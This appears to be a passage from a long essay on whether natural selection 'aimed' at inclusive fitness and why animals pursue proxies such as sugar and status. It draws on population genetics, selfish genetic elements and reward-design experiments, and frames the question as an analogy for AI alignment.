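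Their argument concerns which phenotypes arise by mutation, whereas Dingle, in *Fitness, Optima, and Simplicity* (2022), asks which ones are best. Many demands on organisms, such as a plant's need to stay upright or catch sunlight, come from physics and engineering, and a few equations can describe them. "The best shape for this demand" is then a short description of the shape, by the same reasoning that limits the length of the best policy. Dingle accepts that complex environments can require complex solutions. A molecule that must bind to one particular partner needs a shape that fits that partner, however irregular the partner is.

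Dingle gives one behavioral example, a tournament of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The winning strategy, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A later strategy, Pavlov, did better and was also very simple. As Dingle notes, a strategy isn't exactly a shape, and two successes in one short game are weak evidence about courtship or the care of young.

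*Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) comes closer to modeling behavior. Each organism in the model is a formula that turns environmental cues, such as temperature, into a response, either a physical trait or a behavior. Fitness falls as the response gets further from the best one, with some random noise. An organism's complexity is the number of adjustable parameters in its formula, and the environment's complexity is the number in the formula for the best response. In each generation, every type of organism multiplies in proportion to its fitness.

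In any single generation, the fittest organism usually came from the most complex group. But it had often succeeded by matching that generation's noise, and it tended to do worse in the next. Over a thousand generations, the winners were usually about as complex as the environment, because simpler organisms couldn't follow the environment's real pattern. When that pattern kept changing quickly, simpler organisms won, because the best members of the complex groups didn't have time to become common.

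The model has no mutation, and an organism's success doesn't depend on what others are doing, so it leaves out the arms races that may have made some animals more complex. Rappeport and Nitzan also count parameters, which is only a rough guide to description length. Still, their model scores organisms by how close they come to the best response. That rule is equally short in every environment, and the environment determines how complex the winners become. None of the organisms represents fitness or pursues any goal.

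## Did selection have a single objective to transmit?

The claim that natural selection failed to instill inclusive fitness as an objective assumes that selection had that objective. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI alignment and psychology, doubts this. In Sotala's view, selection favors particular traits, such as dark wings or a fondness for children, and fitness only measures how strongly it favors them. Genetics gives a second reason for doubt, because some genes spread in ways that leave the animals carrying them with fewer young.

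### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. Color depends on one gene with a light and a dark allele, and every moth has two copies of it. Out of 100 moths, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. Each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm. The light allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400/120 = 45. The dark allele goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5.

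The breeder wanted pale moths, and it would be odd to say that the breeder wanted fit ones. The two fitness values measure how much the breeder's choices helped each allele. If the breeder had liked dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness because more of its carriers would have bred. The arithmetic is the same if birds, rather than a breeder, remove the dark moths. Sotala concludes that natural selection, too, is better described as selecting for a color than for fitness.

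The trait that selection favors can change. Pale peppered moths were common in England until factory soot blackened the cities and gave dark moths better camouflage. When the pollution fell, pale moths became common again.

A trait's value can also change as the trait becomes common, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. In a textbook example that Sotala uses, some bushes evolve trunks. A plant with a trunk shades its neighbors and gets more of the water and nutrients, but it has less energy left for fruit. To use invented numbers, suppose a bush among bushes leaves 10 seedlings, a lone tree among bushes leaves 12, a bush among trees leaves 2 and a tree among trees leaves 6. A tree does better than a bush in either setting, so trees take over, and the average falls from 10 seedlings per plant to 6.

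Selection can even return a population to where it started. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote, which helps them while there are unprotected rivals to kill. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favors bacteria that have stopped making it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, leaving the population vulnerable to the toxin again.

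The alignment researcher Leo Gao, replying to Sotala, agrees that calling fitness "the objective" is loose shorthand, but points out that the winning traits are not random. Dark or pale moths spread when their color helps them survive and breed. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to what selection favors than any rule about color. The breeder reverses cause and effect by choosing a color first and then arranging for moths of that color to reproduce.

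Gao's account of natural selection is better because it applies to new cases. Someone who knew only that selection had favored pale wings, then dark, then pale again couldn't predict what it would favor on red brick, but could make a good guess if they knew that it favors whatever leaves more surviving young. The trees fit this account too, since a plant with a trunk always leaves more seedlings than a neighbor without one. The trees do rule out a different objective, the average reproduction of the whole population, because selection can favor an allele that outcompetes its rivals even if it shrinks the population or drives it extinct.

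Gao and Sotala also disagree about whether AI training has anything similar. Gao gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, where a tactic that beats weak opponents stops earning rewards once all the opponents have learned to counter it. Sotala replies that AlphaGo's rewards always came from winning the game, whereas selection first rewards bacteria for making a toxin and then for not making it. But this is not much of a difference, because making a toxin is like using a tactic in Go, and leaving more descendants is like winning.

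Sotala's stronger point is that AlphaGo could work directly toward a winning board throughout its training, while our early ancestors weren't intelligent enough to reason about their descendants. That difference between the learners may be an important reason selection failed to instill inclusive fitness as a goal, but it doesn't show that selection had more than one objective.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

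In 1930, the biologist R. A. Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness varies in a population because of the separate effects of its alleles. Since a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems at first to prove that fitness never falls, and therefore that selection has a single objective. But fitness does fall when trees replace bushes, and many geneticists decided that the theorem held only in special cases.

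Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argues that earlier readers had misread Fisher's theorem. Fisher meant only the part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection, and the theorem holds for that part in general.

For example, suppose half the animals in a population leave 3 surviving young each, the other half leave 4, and the young take after their parents. Average fitness is 3.5. In the next generation the better type makes up four sevenths of the population, which raises the average to about 3.57. The variance is 0.25, and dividing it by the average, as the theorem requires when generations do not overlap, gives the same increase of 0.07. Now suppose food runs short and every animal leaves half as many young. The average drops to about 1.79. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the rise of 0.07 due to selection, and the rest of the change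 is classed as environmental.

Fisher used "environment" broadly to include climate, crowding, other species, and even how an allele's effect depends on the other alleles around it. On Price's reading, selection always makes a species fitter for the conditions of an instant earlier. But the conditions keep changing, so the improvements need not accumulate by any fixed standard, and average fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise. It couldn't keep rising for long, because a species whose numbers kept growing would overrun the earth.

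Price found this disappointing. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) thinks the theorem deserves to be the central result of evolutionary biology. He reasons that selection has no foresight, so a change in a trait's value after selection has acted should not count as part of selection's effect.

Grafen makes a similar case for leaving out the effects of combinations of alleles. If plants switch from crossing with each other to fertilizing themselves, more of them will have two identical alleles of a gene, and this can change their average height even if every plant leaves the same number of offspring. Selection can't have caused that change, and average fitness can change in the same way. The mathematicians Sabin Lessard and Warren Ewens remain unconvinced that the part of the change Fisher isolated is meaningful. Biologists can get the total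 change by adding terms for crowding and a worsening environment, as Fisher did. Grafen's *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* adds them in more detail.

The theorem therefore partly supports Gao. At any moment, selection pushes one quantity upward, whichever traits it favors. But the theorem gives no reason to expect progress toward a fixed goal, and it implies nothing about what animals want.

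### Traits that always occur together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more radical objection in the London Review of Books in 2007. Polar bears are white, which matches the snow. Did selection favor them for being white or for matching their surroundings? A breeder could answer because breeders have reasons in mind, but selection has no mind, and the two traits have always occurred together where polar bears live. Fodor concludes that the theory of natural selection can't distinguish between them, and that something must be wrong with the theory. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether selection's target was fitness or something that always accompanied it.

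Several philosophers and biologists replied in the magazine's letters pages. Tim Lewens quoted the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait, which covers any trait that becomes more common through selection, and selection *for* a trait, which requires that the trait help cause survival and reproduction. One of Fodor's own examples shows the difference. Over forty years, breeders selected silver foxes for tameness, and the foxes also developed floppy ears and short, curly tails. The ears and tails were linked to tameness but did not help a fox get chosen.

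The same distinction applies when there is no breeder. Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher imagine that all the bears with a beneficial mutation for paler fur happened to be born on a Thursday. Selection would not have favored being born on a Thursday, because the day of their birth didn't help the bears catch seals.

This deals with the fox example, but not fully with the bear example. A white bear matches the snow by being white, so both traits belong to the same chain of causes. Lewens, Coyne and Kitcher see no need to choose between the two. Fodor answered that the choice matters because it affects what color we should expect the bears to be if the snow had been orange. Simon Blackburn pointed to hares and birds that change color with the seasons, which suggests that camouflage is generally the useful trait. Fodor replied that hares played no part in selection on polar bears.

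Fodor is right that if two traits have always occurred together in a species' history, that history can't have favored one over the other. Turner's two candidates for selection's objective, copies of genomes and copies of any pattern of information, are one such pair. But a few pairs like this don't make natural selection incoherent, and most possible targets are still ruled out. For example, selection clearly favored bears for catching seals and not for being born on a particular date.

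### Conflict inside the genome

The genes in one animal do not all benefit from the same things. In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) use the title term for stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of an organism's other genes, even if this harms the organism or does nothing for it. Biologists often use a gene's "interest" as shorthand for whatever would make the gene more common.

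A male mouse normally passes each of his two copies of a chromosome to about half his young. Some mice carry the t-haplotype, a block of neighboring genes on one chromosome that are inherited together. In a male with one copy, the t-haplotype impairs the sperm that carry the ordinary version, so well over half of his young inherit it. He therefore passes on more copies of the genes in the block than of their counterparts on the ordinary version. The mice harmed most are those that inherit two copies of the t-haplotype. Many of them die as embryos, and the males that survive are sterile.

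Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, work out when genes of this general kind will spread. Let a single copy of the gene reach a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its carrier's offspring, so that t is 0 under ordinary inheritance and 1 if every offspring gets it. If the gene also costs its carrier a fraction c of its offspring, it spreads when

c < t(1 − c).

If a mouse would normally have 10 young, an ordinary gene in single copy would reach 5 of them on average. A distorting gene that reaches 90 percent of the young (t = 0.8) but cuts their number to 7 ends up in 6.3 of them on average, so it spreads. Single-copy genes on the mouse's other chromosomes then reach only 3.5 young instead of 5. At the same transmission rate, the distorting gene would still spread even if it reduced the number of young by as much as 44 percent.

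The paternal-sex-ratio chromosome of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* is far more destructive. In these wasps, fertilized eggs normally become daughters and unfertilized ones become sons. The chromosome enters an egg in the father's sperm and then destroys all the father's other chromosomes. This leaves the egg with only the mother's chromosomes and the extra one, so it develops into a son, who passes the extra chromosome on in his own sperm. The chromosome gains a carrier, but the father has a son with none of his ordinary genes instead of a daughter who would have carried them.

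Genes within a plant can conflict over whether it makes pollen. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a few genes of their own, and these usually pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen therefore loses nothing, and it gains if the plant uses the saved resources to make more seeds. Genes in the cell's nucleus pass through both seeds and pollen, so they lose one of their two routes into the next generation. Biologists call this loss of pollen cytoplasmic male sterility, and in many species they have also found nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

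Genomic imprinting comes closest to affecting what an animal does for its relatives. Some genes are active only if they came from the mother, and others only if they came from the father. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that a half-sister with the same mother has three more. The animal's maternal alleles have a relatedness of 1/2 to the half-sister, and 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one offspring given up. Its paternal alleles have a relatedness of zero, so they only lose by helping. Relatedness averaged over the whole genome is 1/4, and 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the one offspring given up. A gene active only when it comes from the mother could therefore spread by making the animal help, even though helping lowers the animal's inclusive fitness.

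A similar conflict arises in the womb. A father's alleles gain if the fetus takes more from its mother than is best for her own alleles, because her later young may have other fathers. In mice, the father's copy of one gene produces a growth factor, and the mother's copy of another produces a receptor that removes it. The two effects partly cancel out, and the fetus has no spare if its one working copy of either gene is faulty.

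### The parliament of genes

Organisms behave like coherent, purposeful wholes even though selfish genes and cancer cells could undermine them from within. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) call this the paradox of the organism in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*.

The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested an answer with his image of a "parliament of genes". A gene that spreads by harming the organism also harms most of the organism's other genes. These greatly outnumber it, and any of them can gain by suppressing it.

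In the example of the mouse with 7 young, suppose a gene on another chromosome silences the distorting gene but reduces the mouse's offspring by 1 percent in doing so. The mouse now has 9.9 young, and the suppressor reaches 4.95 of them instead of 3.5. Scott and West show that a suppressor spreads whenever suppression harms the organism less than the distortion does. The distorting gene then loses its advantage and, in their main model, disappears. Distorting genes that do very little damage can survive, since suppressing them would do more harm than they do. But selection tends to make such genes stronger while nothing suppresses them, so they eventually do more harm than suppression would.

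New distorting genes keep arising, so Scott and West also calculate the average distortion over long periods. It depends on what share of the genome would gain, which they write as θ. If distorting genes and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average is roughly

kθ/(1 − θ),

where k is the distortion when nothing suppresses it. In a woman, the genes that would gain from a bias toward daughters, those on the X chromosomes and in the mitochondria, make up about 4 percent of the total. The average distortion would then be about 4 percent of its full strength. For the Y chromosome of a fruit fly, which would gain from a bias toward sons, the figure is about 0.1 percent. The size of the genome and the overall mutation rate cancel out. The formula becomes unreliable when the share that gains approaches half.

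There is good evidence for suppression in the wild. Some X chromosomes bias the sex ratio by killing sperm that carry a Y, and in most species where biologists have found such a chromosome, they have also found suppressors. Crosses between fruit fly species can produce lopsided sex ratios that neither parent species shows, apparently because the crosses separate distorting genes from their suppressors. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly for resistance to a set of genes that kills rival sperm. They found that widespread suppressors were the main obstacle to the spread of these genes, though flies can also become resistant by losing the DNA sequence that the genes target.

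The parliament of genes doesn't always suppress selfish genes. *Ancient gene drives* discusses some that seem to have lasted at stable, intermediate frequencies, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years. Scott and West accept that large distortions will sometimes evolve. Their model also concerns how organisms keep traits that already serve them well, not how such traits arise.

Biologists also disagree on how literally to take the conflict. *The Paradox of the Organism*, a recent book edited by Ågren and Patten, includes a chapter by Scott and West on resolving the paradox with inclusive fitness. But according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, another contributor regards "conflict" between levels of an organism as a metaphor.

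### Organisms as maximizing agents

Even if most of an animal's genes benefit from the same things, those things need not amount to maximizing a single quantity. Grafen published a formal argument in 2006 that they do. It compares changes in gene frequency with the choices of an imaginary agent that picks whichever available action gives the highest inclusive fitness. Roughly, if every animal already behaves as this agent would, selection changes nothing and no mutant can do better. If some animals come closer to this behavior than others, selection favors their alleles.

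The argument assumes that the effects of animals on one another simply add up, which Birch thinks is often roughly true. The philosopher Samir Okasha objects that the argument doesn't cover frequency-dependent selection. That would exclude the trees and the bacteria. And the argument's conclusion is only that animals behave *as if* they were maximizing inclusive fitness.

Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, try to extend the result to cases where effects don't add up. They imagine a rare allele that is hardly ever active. It follows the ordinary rules of inheritance, so whatever spreads it also spreads most of the other genes in the animal that carries it. They therefore measure the genome's "majority interest" by the number of copies of this allele that exist because of the animal. This number is proportional to the number of the animal's own offspring, including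 those it owes to help from relatives, plus its effects on how many offspring its relatives have, weighted by relatedness.

That is close to the popular definition that counts some offspring twice. Fromhage and Jennions avoid the problem by asking what would happen if one animal changed its behavior and the others did not. In the example of two siblings who each give up one offspring and gain two from the other's help, a sibling that helps scores 1 + (1/2 × 2) = 2. If it stopped helping while the other continued, it would have two extra offspring of its own and add none to its sibling's, so it would still score 2. Helping therefore brings no net gain, which is also the result under Hamilton's definition.

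Fromhage and Jennions expect that, in the long run, animals will have traits that score higher on this quantity than the feasible alternatives. They don't claim that the quantity itself rises over evolutionary time, since the environment keeps changing. A gene on the Y chromosome could in theory spread by making fathers kill their daughters to feed their sons. But such complicated behavior would need many genes working together, and most of them would gain from disrupting it. The same reasoning applies to a drive such as hunger, which depends on nerves, hormones and senses that many genes help to build. Minds are therefore among the traits least likely to evolve to benefit only a small group of selfish genes.

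### What this does to the claim of a miss

The argument from human evolution assumes that selection favored organisms according to one quantity. More accurately, selection favored alleles that left more copies than their rivals. For most genes in an organism, this came close to favoring the organism's inclusive fitness. Whether the correction matters depends on the conclusion being drawn.

Sotala distinguishes two conclusions. The weak one is that a drive keeps operating even after it stops having the effects it evolved for, so an AI that pursues a goal in training might not pursue it in a very different setting. The strong one is that selection optimized humans for one thing and they now do something completely unrelated, so we should expect an AI's behavior to bear almost no resemblance to what its developers trained it to do. Sotala accepts the weak conclusion and rejects the strong one,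 partly because people still want most of the things selection favored wanting, including children. Gao thinks the argument needs only the weak conclusion.

If selection's targets were traits like a desire for sex or a fondness for children, it mostly hit them. But by this standard selection could hardly fail, because any drive that spread by helping its bearers reproduce would count as a target. Suppose a school rewards high exam scores in the hope of teaching mathematics, and its pupils become experts at guessing what will be on the exam. Saying that the school was selecting for good guessers all along would help predict how the pupils will behave next year, but it wouldn't explain why they hadn't learned mathematics. Similarly, Sotala's account helps predict which drives people will keep, but it doesn't explain why a desire for fitness isn't among them.

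Conflict between genes doesn't explain the failure either. If it did, we would expect minds to have several rival versions of the fitness goal, perhaps one favoring the mother's relatives and another favoring the father's. Imprinted genes might make an animal a little too generous to its half-sisters, but they don't explain why it would prefer sugar to descendants.

If anything, changing conditions make the absence of a fitness goal more puzzling, because an animal that wanted descendants and could work out how to get them would adjust its behavior as conditions changed.

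## Why do brains want sex, sugar and status rather than fitness?

Wanting descendants is useful to an animal only if it can tell which of its actions lead to them. Most explanations of why brains want other things start from how hard this is to tell. They imply that a creature with little experience and knowledge leaves more descendants by wanting sugar than by wanting descendants. Yudkowsky's historical explanation implies that wanting descendants might now be the better design, at least for humans, but that selection could not produce it from the brains that already existed.

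### Learning from offspring

Suppose birds that eat a certain red berry leave 0.002 more offspring on average than birds that don't. The number of offspring also varies for many other reasons, such as hawks and cold winters, with a standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical bird falls from the average) of 2. The average over n birds then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 2/√n. This equals the berry's benefit of 0.002 when n is a million, and it takes four million lifetimes for the benefit to be twice as large as the error. A bird has only one lifetime, and its final count of offspring comes too late to guide its decisions.

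A taste for sugar lets a bird learn from every bite. Suppose red berries are on average one unit sweeter than blue ones, and the sweetness of single berries of each color has a standard deviation of 2. The average of four berries then has a standard error of 1, and the bird can eat four berries in a minute.

Selection can act on the tiny benefit because it works on whole populations. If 100,000 birds in each generation carry an allele that makes sugar taste good, ten generations supply the million lifetimes. Birds that inherit the allele don't have to learn for themselves that sugar is good for them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) note in *Information, evolution and utility* that the economist Arthur Robson had already made a similar argument. He argued that an animal that valued only descendants would have too small a sample to learn which local foods are good for it, and that valuing certain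 nutrients reduces the problem.

Some dangers give no useful feedback. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp with poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and usually shows no sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who try it and makes the rest sick. The mushroom is deadlier per attempt, but almost everyone who eats one survives and learns to avoid it. Someone who keeps crossing the swamp learns nothing until the bite, and has a 63 percent chance of being dead after 1,000 crossings. An inborn fear is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms, which may be why many more people fear snakes.

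All this makes offspring a bad signal to learn from, but an animal could still have them as a goal. Checkmate can come only at the end of a chess game, yet players aim for it from the first move because they know the rules and can think ahead. An animal that already knew how food, shelter and mating lead to descendants could plan for descendants in the same way.

### Knowing what leads to descendants

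Two founders of evolutionary psychology, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, argue that no animal could get that knowledge through general-purpose learning. Their 1987 paper *From Evolution to Behavior* starts from the point that selection can favor a behavior only by favoring a mechanism that produces it. A herring gull chick pecks at the red dot on its parent's beak, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Neither bird needs any idea of nutrition or descent. But to help relatives in line with Hamilton's rule, an animal needs some way to tell who its relatives are and how close they are, and to estimate how much its help would harm itself and benefit them.

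Cosmides and Tooby propose testing any theory of the mind by asking whether the mechanisms it describes could produce the behavior that evolutionary theory requires without also producing a lot of harmful behavior. The linguist Noam Chomsky had used a similar test against the theory that children learn grammar through simple associations between stimulus and response.

A general desire for fitness that comes with no knowledge does badly on this test. In *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), Cosmides and Tooby argue that such a desire has no general sign of success to follow. Success means a full stomach when feeding and distance when escaping a predator, and nothing an animal can sense goes up whenever its fitness does. Many effects of behavior on fitness are also statistical and visible only over generations. A person who had worked out that sex produces children might still not know that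 mating with a sibling tends to produce less healthy children. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that selection built many specialized mechanisms for tasks such as choosing mates, avoiding disease and raising children.

The anthropologist Donald Symons agrees that the mind has no general mechanism for seeking fitness. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons 1990) argues that researchers can't test how the mind works by measuring whether people's behavior raises their reproductive success. Many of the researchers who took this approach called themselves Darwinian anthropologists. Two of them, Paul Turke and Laura Betzig, predicted in 1985 that human behavior would maximize reproductive success through descendants and other relatives. They studied the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk to see whether wealthier and higher-ranking men had more children. On Symons's view, even if these men did have more children,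 that wouldn't reveal whether they wanted children or only rank and sex.

The biologist Richard Alexander saw the mind as more flexible. He thought that our ancestors' hardest problems came from other people. Rivals and allies change their tactics too quickly for fixed rules to keep up, so selection should have favored minds that can assess a new social situation and work out where their interests lie. Turke and other Darwinian anthropologists also treat reproductive results as evidence about the mind. They argue that if people in very different societies arrange work and marriage in ways that leave more descendants, their minds must respond to new conditions better than a list of ancient rules would. *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* accepts that specialized learning devices exist but maintains that animals also have general ones, which can serve evolutionary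 ends by linking new cues to good outcomes.

Alexander is probably right that human reasoning is too flexible to be a bundle of fixed rules, but this flexibility is weak evidence that people seek fitness itself. A flexible reasoner still needs goals, and one that wanted food, mates and rank would find new ways to get them in every society.

Cosmides and Tooby's argument also has a gap. It gives good reason to think that an animal born ignorant couldn't discover what serves its fitness, but an animal could be born with that knowledge. For example, the pure fitness-seeker that Yudkowsky imagines in *Thou Art Godshatter* could be born knowing that unfocused exploration tends to be useful, and would then explore without feeling curious.

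Pursuing fitness directly would take more knowledge than a genome can easily encode. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a fairly complete description of basic grammar would fill a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would fill thousands and would probably still be a worse guide than our tastes. Selection can make people like carrots slightly more with only a small mutation, as long as people who eat more carrots have more children. For people to understand why carrots are good for them, selection would have to build in the concept of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those effects change reproduction.

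### A model of imperfect information

Samuelson and Swinkels turn this into a mathematical model. An animal gets a single chance to accept or refuse something, such as a meal. If it eats, it has a probability p of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce. If it refuses, the probability is q. The animal doesn't know p or q but has an impression of each. It values success at 1 and the act of eating, for its own sake, at y. If δ is its estimate of p − q, it eats whenever

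y + δ > 0.

Selection favors the value of y that leads to the most successes. When that value is zero, the best animal cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that zero is best only if, on average, eating and refusing are equally good when they seem so to the animal. An animal that understands the world perfectly meets this condition and does best by wanting only descendants. An animal that misjudges these close calls in one direction does better with a liking or dislike that offsets the error.

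In one example, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal judges it perfectly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. An animal that cares only about success succeeds 50 percent of the time. One that also likes eating, with y at its best value of 1/3, succeeds about 52.5 percent of the time. An animal that knew the true value of q would succeed about 55.6 percent of the time without liking food at all, so liking food makes up nearly half of the success lost by not knowing q.

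The strength of a liking therefore depends on what the animal fails to understand, and not simply on how useful the act is. If people like sex and can see which behavior leads to it, they don't need a separate liking for courtship. The chance that a single sexual encounter leads to a birth is only about 2 percent, and it varies with age and health. Mutations can easily make sexual desire stronger or weaker, but could hardly produce someone who knows these odds. Samuelson and Swinkels infer that we are better at working out how to get sex than at calculating its benefits. The same may be true of status. People can see who defers to whom and learn how to rise, but they can't easily estimate how many grandchildren a promotion will bring. (How a brain recognizes status in the first place is a separate problem.)

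Even temptation may be useful. Our ancestors could often judge whether a hunting trip was dangerous, but they could infer little from a run of good years about whether a famine was coming. A liking for meat strong enough to make them eat whatever was in front of them would also have sent them on reckless hunts. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an extra discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten can solve this, because it makes people eat the meat they have without making them hunt more. The same discomfort makes it harder for a modern person to ignore a bowl of cashews on the table than one in the pantry.

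In other circumstances, pursuing a proxy may work as well as pursuing fitness itself. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the abstract of a talk at Simon Fraser University, describes an animal that knows where food is but not that food is good for it. A long history of selection can make up for this by giving the animal a liking for food. Combined with the animal's local knowledge, that liking can produce the best possible choice.

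These explanations account well for why animals like food, but less well for why they don't also want descendants. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, animals always value success itself and like food in addition, and the model implies that they would do worse if they stopped valuing success. If human motives followed the model exactly, people would enjoy steak and sex and would also care a great deal about how many descendants they had.

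### Agents that do better with other rewards

Computer scientists have tested the value of proxies with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that lead to more reward. The reward is a number that programmers usually base directly on the result they want. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked whether an agent might achieve more of that result if programmers rewarded it for something else.

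Their first agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward rules, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Some rules depended only on hunger, and therefore only on fitness. Every rule that beat the best of these also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents that disliked thirst too much spent their time drinking and didn't eat enough.

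In a second experiment, the food was in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward rules made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing nothing, so agents practiced on the empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. When it appeared for agents with the best fitness-based reward, they had to start learning that opening boxes leads to food.

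The most lopsided result comes from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it couldn't see until it reached the worm's square. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird planned its route using what it had learned about the grid, but it couldn't remember which corridors it had just searched.

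| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating worms only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Mostly novelty, with some reward for eating | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it kept expecting worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The best reward gave a weight of 0.989 to actions the bird hadn't taken recently in its current square and 0.147 to eating. This made it search the corridors systematically.

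Real animals also seem to have a drive to explore that doesn't depend on food. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and others in which rats crossed electrified grids to reach such a space. Children start exploring soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to anything else they want.

The comparison favors proxies because each search for the best reward included the fitness-based ones, so the winner could never do worse than they did. The researchers also included novelty because they expected it to help. Still, nothing guaranteed that the gap would be so large, or that every successful rule in the first experiment would penalize thirst. But the experiments favored fitness in another way, because they measured it only by eating. Agents with a fitness-based reward therefore got feedback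 at every meal, while a real animal would have to wait for offspring.

A better planner needs proxies less. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward. A bird that could plan a little often did much better with a reward for novelty. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough for the longest trip to a worm, a reward for worms alone was as good as any other. Sorg and colleagues also hid the worm again and gave one bird a record of the corridors it had searched. That bird ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 75 for a bird without the record but with the best reward, and 6 for one that moved at random.

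This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's result that a fully informed animal should want only descendants. It also raises a difficulty about humans, who can plan years ahead and have long known far more than any squirrel. If proxies make up for weak planning and ignorance, then as our ancestors became more intelligent, proxies should have become less useful and a desire for descendants more useful.

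### Building on old drives

Yudkowsky argues that the drives evolved long before abstract reasoning did. For many millions of years, animals learned from rewards such as the taste of fat, which were immediate and correlated with reproduction in the long run. When brains capable of abstract reasoning appeared, a fairly simple change was enough to make them use it to pursue the old rewards. Replacing those rewards with a single desire for fitness would have required rebuilding the whole system.

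Yudkowsky thinks a human engineer could do that by converting each drive into a stated fact, such as "fatty food usually helps you reproduce", and leaving the organism to reason from those facts. Selection can't make such a coordinated change, because it works through separate mutations and each has to be useful when it arises. For example, if a mutation weakened hunger in a species that had just begun to reason, its carriers would eat less, because they wouldn't yet have the knowledge that would tell them to eat anyway. The mutation would die out, even if weak hunger would be an advantage in a distant descendant with a complete knowledge of nutrition. Yudkowsky compares the result to the human retina, which is built backward, with its nerve wiring in front of the cells that sense light.

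Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward again at every planning depth, so the bird that could look eight steps ahead didn't inherit a reward suited to a bird that could look only two. Selection would have needed to do the same for human ancestors, who instead inherited rewards suited to predecessors that couldn't plan as far ahead.

This explains why old drives survive, but it is a weaker explanation of why selection didn't add a new one. Selection could have added a desire for descendants to hunger and lust without rebuilding anything, and strengthened it in small steps. Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that an earlier human who set out to maximize inclusive fitness would have known too little to do it well. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and biologists have understood many of the causes of reproductive success for only a few decades.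 Yudkowsky speculates that another billion years of selection on intelligent creatures might produce true fitness maximizers.

But people didn't need genetics to want many surviving grandchildren. They have long known that sex leads to children, and they could count their descendants. So a full explanation must cover how genes could have attached a desire to the simpler concept of surviving grandchildren, as well as the lack of a scientific concept of fitness.

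### Better design or accident?

Whether selection "failed" depends on which explanation is right. If a squirrel that wanted descendants would leave fewer of them than one that wants nuts, selection didn't fail by producing squirrels that want nuts. The arguments from feedback and knowledge, the formal models and the experiments all support the view that animals leave more descendants by wanting such proxies than by wanting descendants.

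If Yudkowsky's history is right, "failed" is a fair word, because selection could not replace an older design with a better one, at least for creatures that could reason well enough to use it.

The first account fits most animals, since a squirrel has no way to plan for descendants. Humans partly fit both accounts. Babies have to feed long before they can reason, and even adults don't know enough about nutrition to do without a sense of taste, so a well-designed human would still feel hunger and like sweetness. It is much harder to see what humans gain by not also having a strong desire for descendants, and the historical account is a more plausible explanation for why they lack one.

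Even a more capable designer than natural selection, trying to make the squirrel that would leave the most descendants but limited to a squirrel's brain, would have made it want nuts. So poor optimization can't be the only reason that animals don't want fitness itself. It may be the reason that humans don't, since a more capable designer might have given us that desire.

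## How closely does animal behavior track fitness?

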